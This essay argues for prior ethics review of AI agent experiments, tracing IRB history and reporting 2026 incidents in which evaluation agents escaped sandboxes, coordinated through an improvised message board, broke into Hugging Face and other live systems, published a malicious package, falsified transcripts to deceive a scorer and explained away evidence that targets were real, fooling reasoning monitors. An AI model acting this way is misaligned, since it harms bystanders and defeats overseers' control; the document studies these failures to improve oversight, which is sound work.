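# Ethics review boards for AI agent experiments that can affect the real world

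## How research is reviewed in advance, and why agent experiments usually are not

In prior review, people other than the experimenters examine an experiment's written plan, called the protocol, and can change or refuse it before work starts. American universities and hospitals run separate committees to do this for research on people, on animals and on recombinant DNA. No such committee exists for tests of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out a task over many steps.

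Suppose a team wants to test how well a new model can break into computers. The team gives the model a command line, turns off the filters that normally block hacking requests, and starts several thousand attempts. Researchers who don't work for the model's developer may need its permission, but no committee has to approve the plan, and nobody reviews it on behalf of the people whose servers an agent might reach by mistake. Several evaluations in 2026 harmed or targeted such outsiders, including an OpenAI test in July that led to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two tests with open internet access at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

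### What testers do, and how it goes wrong

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A single evaluation can involve thousands of runs. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built from real flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to turn the flaw into a working attack. To prove success, it must submit a secret string that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. Seven pairings of model and agent software each attempted every task, for a total of 6,286 runs before any follow-up experiments. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos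 Preview, solved 157 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

These runs took place with safeguards off. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that block dangerous requests or actions in released models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that lift some of them for approved security researchers. A side experiment shows why testers ask. When Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's default filters back on GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and the remaining attempts never got beyond reconnaissance. A test under those conditions measures the filters. It gives no idea of what the model could do for someone who got round them. (Lifting the filters does not remove a model's trained reluctance: GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks.)

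Testers also want realism. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, urge developers to move from static benchmarks to dynamic tests that reflect how people will actually use agents. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built such a test for agents that repair broken cloud services. They ran real open-source applications under simulated traffic, injected faults, and deliberately added small, unrelated disturbances because they consider a clean environment unrealistic and too easy. They call the environment "live", but it is a running test cluster with no real customers. For the purposes of prior review, a live system is one that real people or organisations use and that nobody built for the test. A test can be realistic without touching such a system, but a good copy of a production system takes work and no copy of the internet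 is complete, so testers still have a reason to let agents reach live systems.

Researchers normally run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other machines, including live systems. The sandbox is one part of containment, which also includes network limits, monitoring and the means to stop a run. In *ExploitGym*, each agent worked in a container, and a proxy blocked its network traffic except to a short list of sites for installing software packages and build tools. This setup is fairly careful, but it still leaves the agent some outside access because it needs packages to do the work.

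Side effects are changes that an experiment causes to live systems, or to people who did not agree to take part. They can arise when a sandbox has a hole or is configured wrongly, or when an agent with legitimate network access acts outside its scope, the set of targets and actions that the evaluation permits. Agents sometimes depart from the intended method. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview captured the secret string in 226 tasks, but in 69 of these it used a flaw other than the one supplied. GPT-5.5 captured the string in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Usually the agent had come across a better flaw nearby, but in a few runs it gave up on the supplied flaw and searched for new ways in. This all happened inside the test targets and did no harm, so the researchers could treat it as a finding about capability. Gabriel and colleagues cite a less welcome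 case, in which an AI research assistant tried to rewrite the code that imposed its time limit.

This makes it hard to review a protocol in advance, because the protocol describes the intended path. The problem grows with the number of runs. If an agent attacked something outside its scope in one run out of 10,000, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 47% for 6,286 runs. At one run in 1,000, it would be above 99%. Real runs share a model and a sandbox, so the events would probably cluster in fewer evaluations, with more events in each.

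### How an institutional review board works

The American system for reviewing research on people grew out of abuse by researchers. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. Press reports ended the study. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required review boards at institutions seeking Public Health Service money for research on people and set up a national commission to identify ethical principles for such research.

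The commission's answer was *The Belmont Report*, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) published for comment in April. It sets out three principles and how each applies in practice. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able, which in practice requires informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking benefit, which requires an assessment of risks and benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it applies to how researchers select their subjects.

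These principles became the foundation of the Common Rule, the regulation that most federal agencies share. The rule dates from 1991 and stayed virtually unchanged until a large revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It works mainly through institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that usually belong to the university or hospital where the research takes place.

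Whether a study needs an IRB at all depends on two definitions in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), HHS being the Department of Health and Human Services. Research is a systematic investigation, "including research development, testing, and evaluation", designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things:

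- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with that person, and then uses, studies or analyses them; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that identify the person.

A study that meets both definitions follows one of three tracks. Some low-risk categories, such as many surveys and some re-use of stored data, are exempt from most of the requirements, though a few need a limited check by the board. Expedited review covers listed kinds of research that carry no more than minimal risk, along with minor changes to approved studies. "Minimal risk" means no greater than the risks of daily life or of routine physical and psychological examinations. The chair or an experienced member can approve expedited submissions alone, but only the full board can refuse them. Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board,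 which has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. A majority of members must attend, and a majority of those present must approve.

The board checks that the researchers have minimised risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce, and that the researchers select subjects fairly and obtain their informed consent. It can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. Federally supported studies that need certification cannot begin until the funding agency has the institution's certificate of IRB approval. The board can also suspend a study after it has begun.

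The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. When the agencies revised the rule, they declined to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 2017), though the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for trials of the products it regulates. An AI company that pays for an evaluation of its own model is therefore outside the Common Rule, even if the evaluation studies people, unless the company accepts review voluntarily or a partner institution insists on it.

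The current plans for the rule would reduce review. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision that would widen the exemptions for some low-risk research and ease the handling of trivial protocol changes. As of September 2026, the new rule had only been announced as forthcoming, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026).

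### Two gaps

Funding only partly explains the lack of review, because plenty of agent research happens at universities with federal grants. Much of it easily meets the definition of research, which includes "testing, and evaluation," but the definition of a human subject keeps it out of review.

If an agent leaves its sandbox and breaks into a company's server, the company is not a human subject because it is not a living individual. The engineers who lose a weekend to the clean-up are living individuals, and the experiment has harmed them, but they are not subjects either because the experimenters are not collecting information about them. If the agent instead emailed the same engineers so that the researchers could analyse their replies, a board would very likely call them subjects, although this would harm them much less. The duty to seek review therefore depends on whether investigators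 collect information about people, rather than on how much the experiment could harm them. This made sense for a rule rooted in medicine, where the people at risk were mostly the people being studied.

Stolen data is a harder case. If an agent copies customer records and they end up in the experiment's logs, the researchers have arguably obtained identifiable private information, and the second half of the definition might apply. But they learn this only afterwards, and if their protocol ruled out contact with live systems, they had no reason to go to a board beforehand. The Common Rule requires researchers who begin a study without human subjects and later propose to add some to get approval first. That requirement applies to planned changes, so it does not cover an agent unexpectedly escaping its sandbox.

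A federal funder could close part of this gap without new legislation. Under the HHS text, a department head may apply some or all of the policy's requirements to research that the department supports but the policy does not otherwise cover. An agency could use that power to require IRB review of the agent experiments it pays for. The boards would need different criteria, since the present ones concern risks to subjects, and privately funded tests would still not be covered.

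The other gap concerns what a board may consider when reviewing a study. In *Institutional Review Board Approval*, Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady note that the approval criteria tell boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. Writing about clinical trials that use AI, they think this exclusion might limit reflection on harm to communities, though they add that boards might interpret it differently. But without the exclusion, board members could reject a sound study because they disliked the policies its results might support.

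The exclusion applies to some harms from agent research but not others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *ExploitGym* that automated attack-writing can lower costs for criminals as well as help defenders. If an IRB had reviewed *ExploitGym*, it would have had to disregard how attackers might later use the findings. The exclusion does not cover an intrusion during a run, because that is an immediate result of the experiment. Instead, the definition of a human subject keeps such an intrusion from the board. Extending review to protect bystanders would therefore not require changing the exclusion, but letting a board judge whether dangerous knowledge should exist at all would.

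The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees IRBs, has looked at AI mainly as a tool for research on people. The agenda in OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) includes talks on identifying people from their data, telling participants about the use of AI, and how trials use it. No session title mentions tests in which the AI itself might act on outsiders.

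### The "not applicable" answer

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with their papers. It includes a question about whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether participants were told of those risks, and whether the study had IRB approval "or an equivalent approval/review". Clark and colleagues answered "N/A" for their cloud-repair agents, which ran on a test cluster, saying that the work involves no human subjects. Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave the same answer and reason in *AgentFugue*, even though their agents, which work in teams, search the web and visit pages.

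Both answers are correct, because the checklist's guidance reserves "N/A" for papers without crowdsourcing or research on human subjects, and neither team studied anyone. The Code of Ethics of NeurIPS (2026) is somewhat broader than the Common Rule. It calls for review whenever a technical system interacts directly with human participants, regardless of who funds the research, and it accepts an informal review by peers where no formal process exists. But "participants" still means people who take part in the research. The code's section on harms caused by the research process covers participants and data, and its paragraph on security concerns what an application might do after someone deploys it. The code doesn't mention that an experiment could damage other people's computers. Authors also complete the checklist when they submit the paper, after the runs are over.

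*ExploitGym* has an ethics statement but names no ethics board. In the statement, Wang and colleagues say that every flaw in the set already had a patch, that the experiments ran under the model developers' access programmes, and that they would disclose any new flaws responsibly. The access programmes come closest to outside permission, but that permission comes from the two companies that make the models, and both have staff among the paper's authors.

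NeurIPS sends its own experiments to an IRB. In one of them, the *AI Reviewing Experiment*, the organisers recruit consenting reviewers, let them use a language model while they assess papers, and log what they type. Its contact details include the IRB of the University of Texas at Austin. Sending the experiment to an IRB is correct under the present rules, since the reviewers are living individuals and the researchers are studying what they do.

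## OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation and the intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems without being told to. OpenAI had given them tasks from *ExploitGym*, the hacking test by Wang and colleagues, inside a sandbox with no direct internet access. In the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission, let a run continue after a security alert, and restarted the evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal server. A reviewer might have decided differently at each of these points.

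Most of what is known about these decisions comes from OpenAI, chiefly from its technical report of 26 August and a summary released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran an outside inquiry with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers what the agents did but not how OpenAI handled it.

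### What the plan assumed

OpenAI tests models before release to learn what they can do and what safeguards they will need. It wanted to know the upper limit of its models' hacking ability, so it ran *ExploitGym* with safeguards off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so the usual reason for a pre-release test did not apply to it directly. A committee weighing risks against benefits could have asked what OpenAI would do with the result, and OpenAI would have had to justify the test. A reasonable answer is that a developer ought to know how dangerous its internal models are.

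In its first public statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". Agents could install software packages through an internal server that fetched and stored them, and were supposed to reach nothing else. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and its design resembles the one Wang and colleagues used. But the package server could reach the internet, and a great many supposedly separate runs shared it. The evaluation tested how well agents attack software, yet all these runs would stay isolated only if the agents found no serious flaw in one piece of third-party software.

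Other choices made the agents more likely to look for a way out. Wang and colleagues had stopped each attempt after two hours, but at least one of OpenAI's agents was active from 9 to 11 July. OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its public products allow. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The company had trained the research model to keep going, and the evaluation gave agents no accepted way to report that a task could not be done.

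OpenAI also left out protections that had little to do with measuring hacking ability. It did not run these evaluations with its monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag misbehaviour, although it already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work. It also omitted the standing instructions that tell agents in its products to stay within bounds.

### The warnings

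The trouble began during training in May, when agents that lacked a file they needed started leaving notes for one another on the package server, which became an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet and used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. This side effect on a live system came more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI has since said that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

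On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an *ExploitGym* run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By then, agents had held administrator rights on the server for several hours.

OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons for continuing. A hacking evaluation sets off alarms by design, and the activity they had identified was on the company's own network, which makes the decision easier to understand. Still, the package server was not a target in the test. The responders had found agents acting outside their scope, and the decision to continue was left to whoever was on call.

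The run continued for another week. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server, and the next day responders found unauthorised accounts and altered settings that amounted to a full takeover. They shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials, and started a rebuilt version with the known weakness blocked. OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

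OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not know about the message board and did not understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet the responders of 27 June had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. The repair therefore dealt only with a faulty server. The same models went back to the same impossible tasks, still without the missing monitors, and agents were on the internet again within minutes of midnight UTC on 8 July.

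### The intrusion and its discovery

The first disclosure of secrets from Hugging Face's production systems came early on 11 July, about 76 hours after that first outside contact. In between, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and collected 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Once they could run commands at Hugging Face, they gained high-level control across several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours.

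By the end, they had run code on 41 production workers, which process datasets for the site. They had full control of at least one production machine and had taken credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They had also downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data and put part of that data in public repositories. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up the recovered actions in Hugging Face's timeline and gets 17,613.

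Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The software developer Simon Willison notes that it still did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. On 19 July, an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure had led it to stop the *ExploitGym* runs, and investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to learn about the intrusion. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had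 been alerted.

Hugging Face did the first and most urgent work. It detected the intruder, stopped it and began reconstructing events without knowing that the attacker was another company's experiment. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face also closed the two routes agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. JFrog had flaws to patch. OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that agents had used during the incident, and had to notify those services. It helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to models for defensive work, but its public statements mention no compensation.

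OpenAI's experiment also disrupted its own work. The company paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

### What the outside inquiry could establish

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these evaluations. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began and were still active, over 90% took part.

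The runs were not independent, because one agent could post a discovery and hundreds could use it. A low failure rate in agents tested one at a time would have given a reviewer little idea of what they did together. Some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and left.

OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions from its database, but METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the secret strings that count as success, but they expected the scorer to reject strings obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the strings were obtained, so the attack could not have raised the models' scores. A reviewer who compared the agents' instructions with the scoring code might have spotted this mismatch, but probably would not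 have predicted a break-in from it.

OpenAI chose the period for this work, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. It could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that, in making judgement calls, it considered its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

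The data also had gaps. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which METR believes cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of them, in what look like small trials of a method for deceiving the scorer. Many transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading. METR says this model made mistakes and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. I trust the broad numbers more than the more detailed claims about what agents intended.

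The biggest gap for prior review, though, is that the agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the effectiveness of its safeguards. The outsiders therefore did not examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July, and the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

### OpenAI's reforms

Several of the changes OpenAI announced in August resemble parts of a review system. The company is writing a list of severity triggers, which sets out the behaviours staff must escalate and the response each one requires. The triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and breaches of other organisations' security. The company will also specify who may pause or end an experiment, who coordinates notice to affected parties, and who approves a restart.

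The most concrete change is a rule for pausing activity after a serious alert. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning now alert staff, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff had a true alert and saw no need to stop. The new rule would call for a pause after the same finding if someone had classed it as serious enough.

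OpenAI says that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible given the 76 hours available, but the company improved the monitors after studying this incident, so this test favors them. OpenAI also reports that agents attack outside infrastructure over 100 times less often in *ExploitGym* when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. It does not say how this setup affects the hacking score, which a reviewer would need to know before requiring it.

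The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has nevertheless extended it. When the company published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

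OpenAI already had an internal body a little like a review board, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group assesses the abilities of the most advanced models and the adequacy of their safeguards, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. It also oversees the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Above it, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Both bodies helped review the response to the incident.

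Unlike an IRB, the Safety Advisory Group is wholly internal and advises people who can overrule it. OpenAI describes the group's work as reviewing models and safeguards, and does not mention approving the plan for each evaluation. OpenAI could therefore put a research model it does not intend to release through thousands of hacking runs without the group reading a protocol.

### Approval at the start and review after a warning

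A competent reviewer could have improved the plan before the first run. The best change would probably have been to add a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person. Such a monitor does not stop the agent from hacking its assigned target, so the need to measure full ability was no reason to leave it out. The reviewer could also have asked what an agent was supposed to do if a task was impossible, since Wang and colleagues had warned that some tasks might be. Someone with a security background could have asked what the package server could reach and what would happen if an agent took it over.

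I doubt that such a reviewer would have refused the evaluation. It had a sensible purpose and a tested sandbox, and even the server's maker did not know about the flaws that the agents used to get out. The protocol would not have included the possibility that agents in separate runs would organise themselves, and a reviewer working before May would have had little reason to suspect it. The reviewer would probably have approved the evaluation on condition of better monitoring and perhaps a limit on running time. Those conditions might have been enough, but only if people acted on the alerts, and on 27 June they carried on after receiving one.

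The later decisions needed a different kind of review. By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen unauthorised internet access, a message board linking agents that were meant to be separate, and the takeover of an internal server. No one seems to have been required to consider all of this together before the evaluations restarted. If the evaluation team had had a duty to return to the reviewers after a warning, it would have had to explain why the agents did this and what would stop them from trying again. Blocking the known weakness did not answer either question. Waiting for answers would have delayed some internal tests, but Hugging Face would have been spared if the evaluations had stayed off for another week while OpenAI worked out what the agents had been doing.

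OpenAI did this after the second discovery. From 20 July it blocked *ExploitGym* entirely. Each kind of work, including lower-risk cyber evaluations, had to meet conditions on its network access, monitoring and review before it could resume. A duty to return would have required roughly the same two weeks earlier.

Such a duty depends on someone recognising the warning. Staff who thought on 27 June that the run could continue might also have thought there was nothing to report. The duty would therefore have to apply to events fixed in advance, such as any unapproved internet access or any control of a machine outside the assigned target. A board would need to keep this list short. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, agents often succeeded through a flaw other than the one supplied, and a committee that had to meet over each such case would soon stop reading the reports. Someone on call would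 also need the power to pause a run at once, because a committee that meets monthly cannot respond in time to an intrusion that takes 13 hours.

### The Medicare portal

Unlike the July test, which was openly about hacking, an earlier breach came from a task that looked harmless. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

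OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the unauthorised access to Australian government sites "during internal training and evaluation", so this was research rather than a customer's use of a product. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. A board that reviewed only cyber evaluations would never have seen the protocol, because a question on medical spending does not suggest an attack. The combination of a capable agent, reduced safeguards and a path to live systems should have drawn attention.

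OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective search of billions of runs and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. Gibson (2026) notes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI sent the message to a general email address. The agency's security team first read it the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, a delay on the Australian side. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). OpenAI has apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

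Prior review might not have prevented this breach, but it could have shortened the delay in reporting it. A protocol can set a deadline for telling anyone whose systems an agent enters, and name the person at the company who must do it. An affected agency could then start its own checks while the evidence was fresh, instead of learning in September about an intrusion in June.

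## Two evaluations with open internet access: Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox before they could reach the internet. In two other sets of hacking tests, which came to light within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, agents had internet access from the start. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open by mistake, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had opened it on purpose. A committee that read both plans in advance would have seen an open connection only in AISI's, since Anthropic and Irregular both believed theirs was closed.

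### A connection that neither company had checked

Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, an agent broke into the live systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, identified the three incidents the next day, and sent out notices on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

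The agents were working on capture-the-flag challenges in environments built by Irregular. In these challenges, an agent receives a fictional scenario and must find a piece of data hidden on another machine. Anthropic's prompt told the agent that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines it used or attacked could reach the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could look for the data, so the agent's only boundary was the false statement that it had no internet access.

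A committee would have read the same false statement in the protocol and had no reason to doubt it. Someone had to test the connection from every machine the agent could take over. In one of the incidents, the internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so trying an outside address only from the agent's starting point might have shown nothing wrong.

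Reviewing past transcripts also proved unreliable. The July review, which used an AI agent to search the transcripts, missed a group of runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting material for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident among those runs. It dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found nothing else as severe. The total is now four incidents and seven runs.

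All four incidents came from Irregular's environments, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than as separate failures by four models. This explains why the internet connection was open, but not why the agents kept going once they were online. A review board at Anthropic would have had authority over only Anthropic's side of the arrangement, and the error arose between two organisations, neither of which had checked the other's setup.

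### How the agents responded to signs that their targets were real

The fictional company in Claude Opus 4.7's scenario shared a name with a real one. In four runs, the agent could not get the data from its intended target and turned to the real company's website. It eventually wrote in its reasoning in each run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

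The agent seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcript from chosen points with small changes. Without changes, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the agent read data but didn't change it. A direct note from the operator cut the figure to zero.

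Claude Mythos 5 did more to explain away the evidence that it was on the real internet. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the agent had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never seriously reconsidered.

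The internal research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it later recognised the company as real, it declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic called this the behaviour it most wanted to see. By September, Anthropic had replayed the run from that moment and found that the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model might still have stopped later in the other replays, but a reviewer could not have relied on it to do so.

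Of the incidents, the January one, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, might have been the easiest to prevent with better test software. The agent accidentally cut off its own target, saw that the task had become impossible and tried to quit. The quit command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The agent tried to quit seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it reached a third party's machine, took administrator rights and read one person's personal information. In its reasoning, it mostly described the machine as part of the exercise.

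A working quit command would take very little effort to add, and some evidence suggests that agents would use it. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with new instructions that let the agent end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic offered the same option later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of replays. A reviewer could reasonably ask that every protocol include such a command and proof that it works.

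A shorter time limit might also have helped. The seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, compared with two hours in *ExploitGym*. In the run that Anthropic examined in detail, Opus 4.7 first came across the real company at action 1,816 of 2,074. Mythos 5 published its package around action 1,400 of 1,881. A strict limit would have ended both runs earlier, but the test would then have been a poorer measure of what a patient attacker could do.

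### Reasoning as evidence and as a basis for monitoring

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. It based this view on the agents' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation about six weeks later. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were too willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

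The change is based largely on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the original run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the agent had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run. In another experiment, Anthropic added evidence that the system was real just before the agent committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the agent wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. The agent stopped using the original route only when told bluntly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

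Review committees can be fairly confident that an agent's statement that its target is fake is poor evidence that the target is fake, or that the agent would stop if it learned the target was real. The results do not establish what the model "believed", a word Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about. The replays also start from a transcript in which the agent has already misbehaved, which may make further bad behaviour more likely.

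This weakens one of the better safeguards to come out of the OpenAI case, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, designed to review transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, because the same monitor probably caught the research model's incident only because that agent wrote about the harm it had done. A good protocol would have one monitor read the reasoning and another judge the actions and network traffic without it. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after the July disclosures.

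Anthropic's change of mind also supports letting outsiders investigate. In July, METR listed the questions that an external investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to examine all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may look at transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than the fixed period and seven questions that OpenAI agreed to. Until METR's findings are available, most of the public information about what happened in these runs comes from Anthropic.

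### AISI's choice to allow internet access

AISI tests advanced models for the British government, often before their release. In late July it was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had turned off the filters that block hacking requests. They had also given the agents open internet access, partly so that the agents could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. Both choices were standard in the institute's cyber tests.

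Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no real-world harm from them, though it says some had a limited effect outside the test.

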